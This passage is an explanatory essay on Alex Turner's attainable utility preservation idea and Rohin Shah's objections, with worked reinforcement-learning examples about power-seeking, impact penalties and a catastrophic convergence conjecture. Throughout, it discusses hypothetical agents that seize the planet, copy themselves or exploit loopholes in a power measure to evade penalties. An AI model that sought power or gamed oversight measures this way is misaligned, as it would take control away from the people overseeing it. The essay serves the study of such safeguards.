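# Pursuing a goal without becoming more able to pursue it

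## The instruction and the terms needed to discuss it

An artificial agent usually pursues a goal better if it first gathers the means to do so. Some AI safety researchers have asked whether designers could build an agent that works at its task without becoming more capable of it. In a 2020 online discussion, Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, phrased the idea as an instruction: "optimize the objective, without becoming more able to optimize the objective". Rohin Shah, another researcher in the field, replied that he did not know what this meant, and asked what it would be to work on curing cancer "without becoming more able to optimize for 'curing cancer'".

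People want an agent that pursues a goal without becoming more able to pursue it because they want AI systems to do useful work and also want to be able to stop or correct those systems when the work goes wrong. An agent that has collected money, computing power and influence may be able to override their attempts to do so. A better objective might prevent this, but Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that it may be easy to reward an agent for making a widget and very hard to penalise all the harm it might do on the way. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) therefore asks whether people can build smart agents with limited impact on the world before anyone knows how to align such agents fully with human interests. He accepts that a limit on gaining power holds back a well-meaning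 agent as much as a bad one, so nobody could ask an agent under that limit to secure the world's future single-handed.

### Means that serve almost any end

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues for the sake of something else. A medical researcher seeking a cancer cure and a baker seeking a second shop both benefit from money, good information and access to the right buildings, and both need to stay alive. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) was one of the first to make this point about machines. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include self-protection and the acquisition of resources, and even a system with a harmless goal can have them. Marvin Minsky's example was a machine whose only task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture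 in pure mathematics, and which consumes the Earth to build computers that search for proofs faster.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom restated the argument as a claim about convergence. He argued that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so agents with quite different final goals would probably pursue them. Mark Waser had disagreed with the argument in 2008, claiming that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethical behaviour, in which case highly capable systems need not be much of a threat. The argument also does not apply to every goal. An AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, would gain nothing by hoarding them.

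That last case is close to what Turner wanted, but he wanted the agent to keep its original job. It should still make the paperclips or look for the cure, but get no benefit from becoming more able to do so. Cancer research is an awkward test of this because learning what makes a tumour grow is part of the work and also makes the researcher better able to do the rest.

### States, actions and attainable utility

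The terms used in the dispute come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical reward. A simple example is a courier who delivers 10 parcels a day on foot. If she gives up a day of deliveries to repair her broken bicycle, she can deliver 20 parcels a day from then on.

The *state* is her situation on a given morning, either "on foot" or "with bicycle". An *action* is what she does that day: deliver, repair, or stay at home. The *reward function*, R, represents her goal by giving a number to each state or action. Here that number is how many parcels she delivers that day. A *policy* is a rule for what she does in each state, such as "repair the bicycle if it is broken, otherwise deliver".

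Parcels tomorrow count for a little less than parcels today. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number below 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, 10 parcels tomorrow are worth 9 today, and 10 the day after tomorrow are worth 8.1. A more patient agent has a γ closer to 1.

The *attainable utility* of a state, V*(s), is the discounted reward an agent could expect from that state if it acted as well as possible from then on. With the bicycle, the best the courier can do is deliver 20 parcels every day, and the series 20 + 18 + 16.2 + … adds up to 200. The *action value*, Q*(s,a), is the discounted reward she can expect if she takes one particular action today, wise or not, and acts as well as possible afterwards. One equation ties the two together:

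Q*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[V*(s′)]

The value of taking action a in state s is the immediate reward plus the discounted attainable utility of the next state, s′. The E stands for expectation, an average weighted by probability, which is needed because the agent may not know which state will follow. If the repair worked only four times in five, E[V*(s′)] would be four fifths of the value of having a bicycle plus one fifth of the value of being on foot. V*(s) is the largest Q* among the actions available in s.

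Suppose the repair always works. The courier's choices on foot then come out as follows.

| Action | Parcels today | State tomorrow | V* tomorrow | Q* today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver on foot | 10 | On foot | 180 | 172 |
| Repair the bicycle | 0 | With bicycle | 200 | 180 |
| Do nothing (∅) | 0 | On foot | 180 | 162 |

Repairing the bicycle is the best option, so V* on foot is 180. Repairing is best only because she is fairly patient. If γ were below 0.5, she would do better to keep walking and never repair it.

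The symbol ∅ stands for *inaction*, the "do nothing" action with which researchers compare other actions. In the small grid worlds of *Attainable Utility Preservation*, an account of Turner's early experiments, the agent can step in one of four directions or stay put, and staying put is ∅. This baseline is necessary because the world changes by itself. If the council closes the town's only bridge tomorrow, the courier's attainable utility falls whatever she does today. Comparing the state after an action with the state after ∅ excludes changes she didn't cause. On this comparison, delivering on foot leaves her attainable utility at 180, the same as inaction would, and repairing the bicycle raises it by 20. Reading "becoming more able" in this way would allow her to walk her round but forbid the repair, which seems to be at least roughly what Turner wanted.

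But V* measures what the courier could do, so it counts the bicycle before she has repaired it. If she walked every day forever, she would collect only 100. Her V* on foot is 180 because she can repair the bicycle, and the 20 she gains by repairing it is the value of being one day further along. One reader of Turner's posts raised the general worry, asking whether an agent that can become more able doesn't already have that ability. Turner replied that there is a big difference between a return an agent can get from where it now stands and the position of an agent that has taken over the planet. There surely is, but V* reflects that difference only to the extent that getting from one position to the other delays or reduces reward, or might fail.

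Treating R as the agent's goal is also a simplification. Turner has since added a warning to the top of several of these posts. He now thinks that reward adjusts an AI system's inner workings bit by bit during training, and that it is a mistake to assume the reward function describes what the system is trying to achieve. The formal argument is about an idealised agent that does pursue R and, in most versions, plans perfectly.

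### From ability to catastrophe

Attainable utility is relative to a goal. *Power*, as Turner uses the word, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The bicycle gives the courier a little power, since she can also ride it to see friends or to reach a better job. Knowing which houses have a broken doorbell makes her better at delivering parcels but at hardly anything else. Turner's instruction limits the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, while the danger he is concerned about comes from power, so he needs a reason to think that limiting one will limit the other.

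Part of that reason is a claim Turner calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture. The conjecture is that optimal policies for an unaligned goal tend to cause a catastrophe because the agent has an incentive to gain power. An optimal policy is one that achieves V* from every state. Turner defines a goal as unaligned if at least one policy that is optimal for a very patient agent does something other than what people want. A catastrophe, for a given agent, is an event that destroys its ability to get what it wants. An asteroid strike is a catastrophe for nearly every agent, including people, trout and machines. Turner thinks most human catastrophes are of this general kind, because human values are not so delicate that a single odd event could ruin the whole future.

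He rests the conjecture on two further claims, that people's long-run prospects remain reasonably good as long as they keep control over the future, and that an agent realistically has reason to take that control away only to gain power for its own goal. He allows exceptions. An agent whose reward function makes inaction the only optimal policy is unaligned but harmless. An agent that values human suffering for its own sake would be catastrophic, but power-seeking would not be the root cause. He also restricts the conjecture to agents acting in the real world or a comparably rich environment, since an optimal player of noughts and crosses is not dangerous. The conjecture covers only the effects of a single capable agent, not the harm that many such agents might cause together.

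If the conjecture holds, an agent with no incentive to gain power should have no catastrophic optimal policy. Turner argued that an agent would want power to pursue its own goal, so removing the benefit of becoming more able to pursue that goal should also remove the motive for gaining power. Shah did not accept the last step. He thought that keeping an agent's power low would probably work, but that telling it to optimise R without becoming more able to optimise R was a different and obscure proposal.

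Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, doubted the conjecture itself because pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change could all be global disasters without anyone taking over the world. She imagined an AI system whose task is to design new viruses in a laboratory. If it carelessly let one escape, the virus might kill most people on Earth, and the AI would have gained no power. The example does not strictly refute Turner, who wrote "tend to" and had himself mentioned an AI that sets off a nuclear war by mismanaging a power grid. But it weakens his use of the conjecture, because moving from "this agent does not seek power" to "this agent is safe" is reasonable only if such accidents are rare, and his argument does not show that they are. Turner put his own confidence in the conjecture at 70 per cent.

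### What is in dispute

Three questions about the instruction are easy to confuse: whether it has a definite meaning, whether any equation captures that meaning, and whether an agent that obeyed it would be both safe and useful.

Turner and Shah disagreed most sharply about what the instruction means. Turner found the idea natural, and compared it to a manager's order to make a lot of paperclips this month without expanding the factory. Shah could find no difference between optimising over time and becoming more able to optimise, except for actions with immediate benefits. Someone could agree with Shah and still think some other limit on an agent's power was worth having.

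An idea can also be clear even if every formula for it has a loophole. Turner's formulas all belong to *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a family of methods that reduce an agent's reward when it changes what it could attain. In the standard version, which he described on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), the designers give the agent a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and it loses reward according to how much it changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals. In the first experiments, those other goals were random. The version closest to the instruction measures the agent's ability to achieve its own goal instead. At the end of his 2020 series, Turner put a 65 per cent probability on the view that, for superhuman agents, penalising gains in the ability to achieve their own goal is better than penalising gains in the ability to achieve other goals. He put a 25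 per cent probability on there being a simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe.

Turner was more confident about the idea behind the formulas. He thought that, if the conjecture was true, an agent that correctly implemented the concept had an 85 per cent chance of not causing a catastrophe. He gave the conjecture itself a 70 per cent chance, which makes the chance of both about 60 per cent. Readers of the series also questioned whether such an agent would be useful. One asked whether an AI system tasked with inventing a better solar cell would break the rule by first reading a materials science textbook, since knowledge is a form of power. Turner answered that this depends on how much power the reading brings compared with other plans, since the agent would prefer plans that gain no unnecessary power. Another reader objected that a really good solar cell makes its owner richer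 and more powerful at other people's expense, so an agent under this constraint might have to avoid inventing one.

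## The case that the instruction makes sense

Turner argues that an agent seeks power to serve its own goal, so penalizing it for becoming more able to serve that goal should remove the motive. The designers can impose this penalty without working out what people value, because they only need to know the goal they gave the agent.

He also had a reason for measuring ability by the agent's own goal. Suppose the designers of an agent that makes paperclips penalised gains in a stand-in for power, such as the agent's ability to stay switched on. A clever enough agent might find a plan that made it vastly better at making paperclips without changing its chances of staying on. If the designers instead penalised gains in its ability to make paperclips, any such plan would by definition increase what they were penalising. The agent might still get round their measurement of that ability, which later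 became a problem for the equations.

### The factory manager

When Shah said he didn't know what the instruction meant, Turner answered with the example of a factory. The owner tells the manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but warns that he will fire him for increasing production capacity or upgrading the machines. The manager can't add a second production line, but he can order wire before it runs out and service a machine that starts to rattle.

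The closest Shah could come to interpreting the instruction was "be short-sighted", meaning take whatever reward is available now and ignore the future. He thought an AI system limited in that way would be useless. Turner's manager, however, plans ahead. Suppose the factory can make 1,000 paperclips a day. A careless manager who loses five days of a 30-day month to a breakdown makes 25,000, and a careful one who prevents it makes 30,000. The careful manager does better by planning ahead, but the factory can still make only 1,000 a day.

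Turner then asked Shah to consider three plans. In the first, the agent makes ten paperclips a day. In the second, it makes ten a day and also takes over the planet and a paperclip conglomerate that could make millions a day but never does. In the third, it takes over the planet and makes the millions. The first two plans produce the same number of paperclips but leave the agent with very different abilities, so how many paperclips it makes and how many it could make must be different quantities.

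I think the second plan supports Turner's case more than it first seems to. In that plan, output is modest but people have lost control of the planet anyway. A limit on ability excludes it, while a limit on output doesn't. An agent with a quota might even have a reason to choose it, since owning the conglomerate would make the quota very secure. This answers one of Turner's readers, who wondered why anyone would ask for "paperclips" when they could ask for 100 paperclips and avoid the danger.

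So output and ability can differ. But for the instruction to make sense, Turner needs the stronger claim that an agent can hold its ability fixed while maximizing its output. The factory example helps less here, because the owner asked for "a lot" of paperclips, and a manager can satisfy that by running the existing machines well. If the owner paid him for every extra paperclip without limit, he would look for ways to raise output without adding capacity, such as retraining the staff or finding better wire, and the owner would have to decide whether each one counted as capacity. Shah put a list of such cases to Turner, and they are hard to settle.

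The owner can also check capacity easily by counting the machines and looking up what each one can produce. This measure doesn't depend on this month's output. It is much less clear what someone would count in a cancer laboratory.

It is also unclear what capacity should be compared with. Turner said that the manager may prevent breakdowns as long as capacity doesn't rise above its starting level, but his formal work compares an action with inaction. If the rattling machine will fail tonight unless someone services it, servicing it keeps capacity at this morning's level, which is well above the level that would result from inaction. The manager would keep his job under the first comparison but lose it under the second. The owner's order may sound so clear partly because ordinary speech doesn't force anyone to choose between the two.

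### The idealised agent

Turner named the idea AUP_conceptual to keep it separate from any particular equation. It is an imagined agent that is rewarded for its task and penalized in proportion to how much its actions change its power, in the everyday sense of the word. When Shah pressed him on that sense, Turner suggested that power concerns opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and exploit. Gaining a great deal of money would then count as gaining power, even for an agent that had foreseen the money all along. Attainable utility, V*, differs because it includes much of the value of the courier's bicycle before she has repaired it.

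His example is again an agent that makes paperclips. It shouldn't build lots of factories or copy itself, but it shouldn't sit idle either. He wanted to encourage a narrow improvement in the efficiency of paperclip production, which he later described as reading *Paperclips for Dummies* and making a few extra paperclips. He claimed that the agent's best plan wouldn't be catastrophic if his conjecture about power and catastrophe was right, but not that the best plan would be this kind of narrow improvement.

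But an agent that has read the book is more able to make paperclips. Taken literally, the instruction forbids reading it, and the factory owner would have to fire a manager who made production more efficient in this way. AUP_conceptual allows reading the book because a little knowledge of paperclips gives the agent hardly any power over anything else. Turner treated the instruction and AUP_conceptual as the same idea, and they do have much the same effect on an agent bent on taking over the planet. But they differ on the small improvements in skill that most useful work involves.

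Turner's main claim for AUP_conceptual was that it avoids problems that had held up earlier attempts to limit an agent's impact. Those attempts mostly tried to minimise physical change, or to keep as many states of the world as possible within reach. Designers following the first approach have to say which physical changes matter. If an agent jumbled up stars that nobody could ever reach, the physical change would be enormous, but almost nobody would be worse off. AUP_conceptual ignores the stars because moving them gives the agent no more power here. Because the agent only has to consider its own abilities, designers don't need to list forbidden effects or check that it divides the world into the same objects as people do.

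The agent also doesn't have to trace distant consequences. Turner imagined an agent in a maze that can go north, which somehow causes a tornado in the east, or south, which somehow causes a volcano to erupt in the west. An agent held responsible for all its effects would need to work out which disasters it caused. Turner's answer was to ignore this question, because the agent has no motive to cause either disaster unless the disaster helps it gain power, and the penalty removes that motive. This is a good answer to the worry that an agent will seek out harm, but it doesn't address harm that the agent causes by accident or harm that happens to score well.

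One reader gave an example of the second kind. Suppose an AI assistant is meant to keep someone healthy, but its designers wrote the goal so badly that it scores highest when the patient is dead, since dead people can't fall ill. Killing the patient would give the assistant no power and would probably lead people to switch it off. Turner agreed that an agent under his constraint might still do bad things like this, but said they weren't catastrophes in his sense because they didn't threaten humanity as a whole. Krakovna's escaped virus raises the same difficulty, and Turner's reply doesn't cover it because the virus would threaten humanity as a whole.

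Shah had a different complaint, that it is easy to solve a problem "conceptually". If designers may assume that an agent correctly avoids gaining power in the everyday sense, they might as well assume that it is nice, follows norms, or does what people mean. Each of these would also prevent catastrophe if someone could implement it. Turner replied that it isn't obvious whether penalising power would be enough, so the question is worth asking even before anyone has a perfect formula. Shah recognised that power has an advantage over niceness, because there is more hope of defining it without mentioning human beings. After further discussion in private, Turner clarified that he was claiming only that the concept was right, which he considered only mild evidence that a real version would work for a superintelligent agent.

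Turner conceded that the penalty would hinder well-meaning agents too, but he expected agents under it to do useful work. A flawed goal contains some information about what people want, so an agent told to make paperclips will prefer plans that make some. If people dislike what it starts to do, they can switch it off, because it hasn't gained power over them. He also said he hadn't yet fully turned the idea into a working equation.

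### How heavy a penalty

A reader of the series expected such an agent either to make very few paperclips or to have a large impact, since people make paperclips in factories and factories change what other people can do. Turner asked how a few paperclip factories would have a large impact in real life. He also pointed out that AUP_conceptual doesn't ban every gain in power. The agent weighs its score on the task against a penalty, and the designers choose the penalty weight, λ. They can start with a very heavy penalty and lower it slowly until the agent picks a reasonable plan.

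Suppose the task score runs from 0 to 1. Running the factory well scores 0.3 and brings one unit of power. Seizing the planet scores 1 and brings ten units. The agent picks the plan with the highest score after subtracting λ times the power gained.

| λ | Do nothing | Run the factory | Seize the planet | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | −4 | Do nothing |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −1 | Run the factory |
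| 0.05 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | Seize the planet |

As the designers lower λ, the agent starts work when λ reaches 0.3 and doesn't turn to conquest until λ falls below about 0.08. Turner proved more generally that there is a safe range of weights in between if catastrophic plans need, say, ten times as much power as reasonable ones, the score has an upper limit, and the reasonable plans don't score too poorly.

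The upper limit is essential. Suppose instead that the score is the number of paperclips per day, with ten for running the factory and a million for seizing the planet, and that the power gains are still one and ten. Then λ has to be above 100,000 to make seizing the planet unattractive, but below 10 to make running the factory worthwhile. No weight does both, so as the designers lower λ, the agent goes straight from doing nothing to taking over, and the reader's objection is correct. If the measure of power put the gain from seizing the planet at a million units instead of ten, any weight between 1 and 10 would produce a working factory. Adjusting the weight therefore answers the objection only if the measured gain in power grows quickly enough with the gain in output, and AUP_conceptual has no formula for checking whether it does.

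Even with a safe range, designers could start with too weak a penalty. Turner asked his readers to find the remaining danger for a team that has proved the range is wide and is about to launch its agent. The team knows from its proof how far it can relax the penalty after the agent begins doing useful work, but not whether its opening value is strict enough. He suggested starting with an allowance equal to the impact of making one paperclip and increasing it by that amount each time.

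Turner accepted that agents under the constraint wouldn't be competitive at many tasks. He expected them to do better at jobs of limited scope, such as putting apples on plates, construction work or perhaps answering questions. He also thought that impact limits put whoever uses them at a serious disadvantage, which gives developers a reason to loosen them. By the time of his 2021 interview on AXRP, this had made him less hopeful about using such limits on advanced AI. Even if researchers succeeded and every developer had a knob for setting how much impact an AI system may have, he thought companies would be under pressure to turn it a little further than their rivals. With many companies deciding independently, he expected that one would turn it too far.

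## The case that optimising and becoming more able cannot be told apart

Someone must know what an instruction forbids before companies can argue about how strictly to apply it, and Shah doubted that anyone knew what this one forbids. He gave two arguments against it. The first is based on what the instruction's words mean and, if it works, shows that the instruction forbids nearly everything useful. The second, based on what a perfect planner can foresee, would show that it forbids nothing.

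### The argument from meaning

Shah took the two halves of the instruction and asked how they differ. In numbered steps, his argument is this:

1. To optimise X is to act over a period of time so that X ends up as high as possible.
2. To become more able to optimise X is to act now so that later actions can raise X further than they otherwise could.
3. An action can raise X only by bringing reward at once or by improving what later actions can achieve.
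4. So an agent that optimises X without becoming more able to do so may act only for immediate reward.

Shah left step 3 unstated, but the equation for action value supports it, since its only two terms are the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. If the agent gets no credit for improving the next state, only the immediate reward is left. An agent that goes by immediate reward alone is *greedy* in the technical sense. Shah also made this argument in algebra, against Turner's equations.

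His conclusion is slightly too strong, because Turner's instruction forbids an agent to gain ability but still lets it look ahead to avoid losing ability. Suppose the courier could run her round instead of walking it, which would let her deliver 12 parcels today instead of 10 but leave her in bed tomorrow. A greedy courier would run, because she would deliver more parcels today. A courier under Turner's instruction may walk, since walking leaves her exactly as able as staying at home would. She also has a reason to walk, because she would deliver 20 parcels over the two days instead of 12.

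Shah's argument is much stronger for tasks that give a reward only at the end. Suppose the courier has a single parcel to deliver, for a reward of 100, to a house two days' walk away. With γ = 0.9, her attainable utility is 81 when she sets out, 90 after a day's walk and 100 at the door. If she stays at home, it remains 81. Each day's walk therefore makes her more able to deliver the parcel, whether we compare her with someone who stayed at home or with herself on the first morning. The factory manager could keep his job if the owner chose the right comparison, but no comparison helps the courier. She can obey the instruction literally only by never setting out. Curing cancer looks more like this walk than like her daily round if most of the reward comes with the cure.

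Shah's complaint was that nobody could separate gaining ability from pursuing the goal. Turner could reply that his penalty is weighted, so the courier may deliver the parcel if it is worth more than the penalty on her gains in ability. But this doesn't answer Shah, because a weighted penalty only separates small gains from large ones.

### The factory questions

Turner offered the factory manager as an example of someone who isn't greedy and still obeys. Shah answered that the order made sense to him only because the owner had named two things he understood, production capacity and machine upgrades. Even then he couldn't apply it, because he was uncertain whether the manager would be increasing capacity if he repaired broken machines, bought a new factory, forced his workers to work longer hours, spread propaganda so effective that other people gave him their paperclips, or found that steel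 from a different source reduced the defect rate.

The answers depend on what the owner has already decided to count. Here are three possibilities.

| What the manager does | Owner counts machines | Owner counts usable paperclips his factories can make in a day | Owner counts every paperclip he could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs a broken machine | Allowed | Depends on the comparison | Depends on the comparison |
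| Buys a new factory | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Imposes longer hours | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Spreads propaganda | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Uses better steel | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The three owners agree only about the new factory. An owner who counts machines can check his rule in an afternoon, but it leaves his manager free to exhaust the workers and deceive the public. A rule that counts every paperclip the manager could get forbids both, and its measure is the closest to attainable utility. However, it also forbids better steel, which most owners would welcome.

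This is especially awkward for Turner, because one attraction of AUP_conceptual was that designers wouldn't have to list forbidden effects. If they have to list what counts as capacity instead, they still have much of the same work to do.

Hard cases don't show that a distinction is empty, though. London is clearly not a village, even though nobody can say exactly when a village becomes a town. A plan to make ten paperclips a day and also take over the planet is about as clear a case, and all three owners would forbid it. But hard cases matter more for a powerful optimiser than for a manager. A manager who wants to keep his job avoids doubtful actions, while an agent that maximises output will look for any that the measure happens to permit, because they let it make more paperclips without penalty. If the measure penalises new machines but not longer hours, the agent will keep the staff working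 through the night.

### The argument from perfect foresight

Shah's other argument grants that "more able" has a definite meaning and takes the one Turner had given it. In his 2020 series, Turner explained an event's impact on an agent as a change in how much the agent expects to be able to attain. From there the argument goes:

1. An agent becomes more able only when it comes to believe that it can attain more than it previously thought.
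2. An optimal agent in a perfectly predictable world knows from the start what its best plan will bring.
3. Nothing that happens while it carries out the plan gives it a reason to revise that belief.
4. So by its own lights it never becomes more able, and a penalty on becoming more able never applies.

Over the two-day walk, the courier's V* rises from 81 to 100, as she knew on the first morning that it would. But the total she expects from the whole journey never changes. That total is the reward she has collected so far, discounted back to the start, plus γᵗV*(sₜ), where t is the number of days gone and sₜ is her state on that day.

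| Days gone (t) | Discounted reward so far | V*(sₜ) | γᵗV*(sₜ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, at home | 0 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 1, halfway | 0 | 90 | 81 | 81 |
| 2, at the door | 0 | 100 | 81 | 81 |
| 3, parcel delivered | 81 | 0 | 0 | 81 |

The same holds for any goal. Call the total Mₜ, and let Rₜ be the reward on day t. Over one day the agent collects γᵗRₜ, and the value of its new state replaces the value of its old one, so the total changes by

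Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ = γᵗ [Rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)]

If the agent takes the best action in a predictable world, V*(sₜ) equals Rₜ + γV*(sₜ₊₁) by definition, so the bracket is zero. If it takes a worse action, the bracket is negative. The agent's own choices can therefore lower its total but never raise it. For instance, the courier's total falls from 180 to 172 when she delivers on foot instead of mending her bicycle.

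Turner agreed, and pointed out that the idea still fails when outcomes are random, because the bracket is then zero on average. Suppose the bicycle repair works four times in five, and the courier can try again the next day if it fails. Her total is then about 175.6 before she starts. A successful repair raises it by 4.4 and a failed one lowers it by 17.6. Since success is four times as likely as failure, the average change is zero. Turner called this the conservation of expected attainable utility.

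Mathematicians call a quantity like this a *martingale*, which means that the best forecast of its value tomorrow is its value today. *Policy Evaluation and Temporal-Difference Learning in Continuous Time and Space* (2021) shows that, for an agent with a fixed policy, the total is a martingale exactly when the value function satisfies the Bellman equation, the rule that ties today's value to tomorrow's. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) has a similar theorem for a decision-maker who has to reach a target before dying out, in which the value process is a martingale exactly when the decision-maker's actions conserve V*. Luck can still move an agent's rewards far from what it expected, and *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan, 2024) uses a related martingale decomposition to work out how far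 they are likely to move. Turner and Shah do not disagree about any of this.

A penalty on changes in the agent's own expectations would therefore be useless against a perfect planner. If an agent has intended to seize the planet since its first day, its attainable utility has always included the planet, so the seizure incurs no penalty. Shah added that this was fine, because nobody will build a perfectly optimal agent. But a very good planner is rarely surprised, so the penalty would be smallest for the agents that people have most reason to worry about.

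The argument doesn't cover every way of measuring ability. V* itself rises during the walk, and mending the bicycle leaves the courier 20 better off than inaction would. Shah accepted that designers could get a result by comparing the agent's beliefs with "dumber" ones, such as what it would expect if it did nothing, or acted at random, for a while and then acted as well as possible. But if the agent could start just as well tomorrow, this comparison measures only what it loses by waiting. For a patient agent with γ = 0.99, a day's delay reduces the value of the prize by 1 per cent, so a day's progress towards taking over the planet would be measured as a gain of 1 per cent of the planet's value.

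Turner asked what people compare an agent with when they think it is gaining power. He said that in a sense the agent always had the power, and people only come to realise it. This made him more pessimistic about finding a clean formula for "don't gain power". He suspected that people use a rough, possibly clumsy rule of thumb to judge when someone else is becoming powerful.

### Opportunities a person could use

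Turner still didn't think perfect foresight counted against AUP_conceptual, because power in its everyday sense depends on which opportunities a person could exploit. An onlooker can say an agent has gained power even if the world is secretly deterministic and the agent foresaw everything.

Turner developed the idea in a short talk under his forum name, TurnTrout. In his example, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. You are still quite powerful if power is measured by the best you could possibly do, because brains are insecure systems and some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate everyone who saw it. The best plan for almost any goal would begin with those twitches. But you have no way of finding them, and anyone watching would call you powerless. Turner therefore proposed measuring power by how well a human-level planner could achieve various goals from a given situation.

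To apply this to the courier, let the yardstick be a planner who can ride a bicycle but cannot mend one. While the bicycle is broken, this planner can only walk, and expects 100. Once the courier has mended it, the planner could ride it and expect 200. Allowing for the day lost to the repair, the planner's total rises from 100 to 180, while the courier's own total has been 180 all along. So Turner has found something that does increase. He does this by rejecting step 1, so that whether an agent has become more able no longer depends on what the agent believes.

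Two of Turner's listeners found weak points. Ben Pace asked how anyone would determine which plans a human can find. Turner suggested limiting how much the planner has observed, or stopping its search after a certain time, but said he had no clean answer yet. Rob Miles asked how power can ever change, since someone in a box who can think of a good plan for getting out would seem to already have the power they would have outside. Turner called this "the big issue" with defining power by optimal value. Someone who thinks the box is too hard to escape, and is then let out by a stranger, will think he has gained a lot of power. Gains in power then depend on surprise again, as Shah had said they must. The human-level planner is useful because more things surprise it than surprise the agent.

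Shah's complaint about "dumber" beliefs applies here too. Using them means giving up the AI system's own understanding of its environment, and he expected the results to vary a good deal between environments. Suppose that instead of mending the bicycle, the courier acquires a crate of parts from which only a brilliant engineer could build a van. The human-level planner can do nothing with the crate, so its expectation stays at 100 and the penalty is zero. An agent much cleverer than people could collect many such crates, and people would hardly know what to take away from it. Turner acknowledged that his definition had "some strange edge cases", and this one gets worse as the agent becomes more capable.

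Turner answered Shah's "be nice" objection by saying that a limit on power, at least, has nothing to do with human values in particular. Shah replied that penalising power still requires the AI system to know something about humans. He seems to be right, since power is measured against a model of what people can notice and do. Such a model is probably easier to build than a model of what people want, because designers can give people a problem and see whether they solve it. But Turner had hoped that the agent would need to consider only its own abilities.

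### Senses of "able"

Philosophers have long distinguished senses of "able" that the two men sometimes conflated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a ball and racquet. She has the *specific* ability to serve, because nothing prevents her from serving. An equally trained player who is miles from a court and has no racquet has only the *general* ability.

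V* fits neither sense, because it includes the serve of a player who is far from a racquet, but discounts it for the time she needs to fetch one. That is why Shah could say that an optimal agent already has its future powers. When Turner says that an agent gains power by taking over a conglomerate, he means something closer to specific ability, since the agent can now do immediately what it previously had to work towards.

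Neither sense of ability gives him quite the instruction he wanted. If the instruction forbids gains in general ability, the agent may not practise or study, but it may seize the conglomerate, because it already had the skill to run one. If the instruction forbids gains in specific ability, it rules out the seizure, but also the courier's two-day walk, because reaching the door makes her able to hand over the parcel, which she couldn't do from home.

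The soldiers illustrate a different distinction, between *simple* and *intentional* abilities. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die had the simple ability to roll it, but an intentional ability requires some control. The person facing the soldiers has only the simple ability to make the right twitches. Turner's exploitable opportunities are roughly intentional abilities, at a human level of skill. Philosophers run into the same difficulty as Pace. On one analysis discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can do something if some "practically available" action would achieve it when tried, but proponents of this analysis don't reduce "practically available" to anything simpler.

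### Where the exchange ended

Turner told Shah that the questions about longer hours, steel and cancer were good ones, but he didn't answer them individually. He said he still had an intuition that "there's something here", and that he wanted either to discuss the questions more fully in a later post or to think more and then explain why he agreed with Shah. He told Krakovna that Shah and others had given good arguments that his preliminary equations didn't work as well as he would like, but that he still felt there might be a better way to implement the idea.

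Shah suggested that anyone who wanted a neat definition of gaining power might look at worlds with several agents, where no agent can be "larger" than its environment and so none can have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what will happen. Stavrianos later worked on extending Turner's definition of power in that direction in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, as part of a research project that Turner mentored. A courier with rivals can be surprised by them, so step 2 of the argument from foresight would no longer hold. But she would still have to decide whether finding a quicker route counts as delivering parcels or as becoming better at it.

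## Penalising an agent for gains in its own goal

Near the end of his 2020 series, Turner tried to write the instruction as an equation. He began with the standard AUP penalty and changed it one step at a time, numbering the results equations 2 to 5. The example below, which isn't Turner's, shows what each change does to an agent's behaviour.

Suppose an agent runs a hospital for cancer patients. It starts in state L, where its methods are poor and a day of treatment earns a third of a point. If it gives up one day of treatment for research, it moves to state H, where a day of treatment earns a whole point. Doing nothing earns nothing and doesn't change the state. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, treating patients every day in H is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The best plan in L is to do the research at once, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

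| State and action | Points today | Next state | V* of next state | Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, treat | 1/3 | L | 9 | 8.43 |
| L, research | 0 | H | 10 | 9 |
| L, nothing (∅) | 0 | L | 9 | 8.1 |
| H, treat | 1 | H | 10 | 10 |
| H, nothing (∅) | 0 | H | 10 | 9 |

Research triples what the hospital achieves in a day, yet V* rises only from 9 to 10, because V*(L) already includes the benefit of research the agent hasn't done yet. In the same way, the courier's V* included the benefit of a bicycle she hadn't repaired. If we instead value each state by a fixed rule of treating patients every day, L is worth 3.33 and H is worth 10. The contrast is sharper when the agent discounts the future less. With γ = 0.99, V* rises from 99 to 100, while the value of the fixed rule rises from 33.3 to 100.

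### From equation 2 to equation 5

The standard penalty that Turner and colleagues use is an average over a set of auxiliary goals. In his series Turner used a single auxiliary goal, such as staying switched on, and divided the change by the value of inaction so that the penalty measured a proportional change. Because a clever agent might get round any such stand-in for power, he then replaced it with the agent's own goal, R:

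Equation 2: R(s,a) − λ |Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,∅)| / Q*(s,∅)

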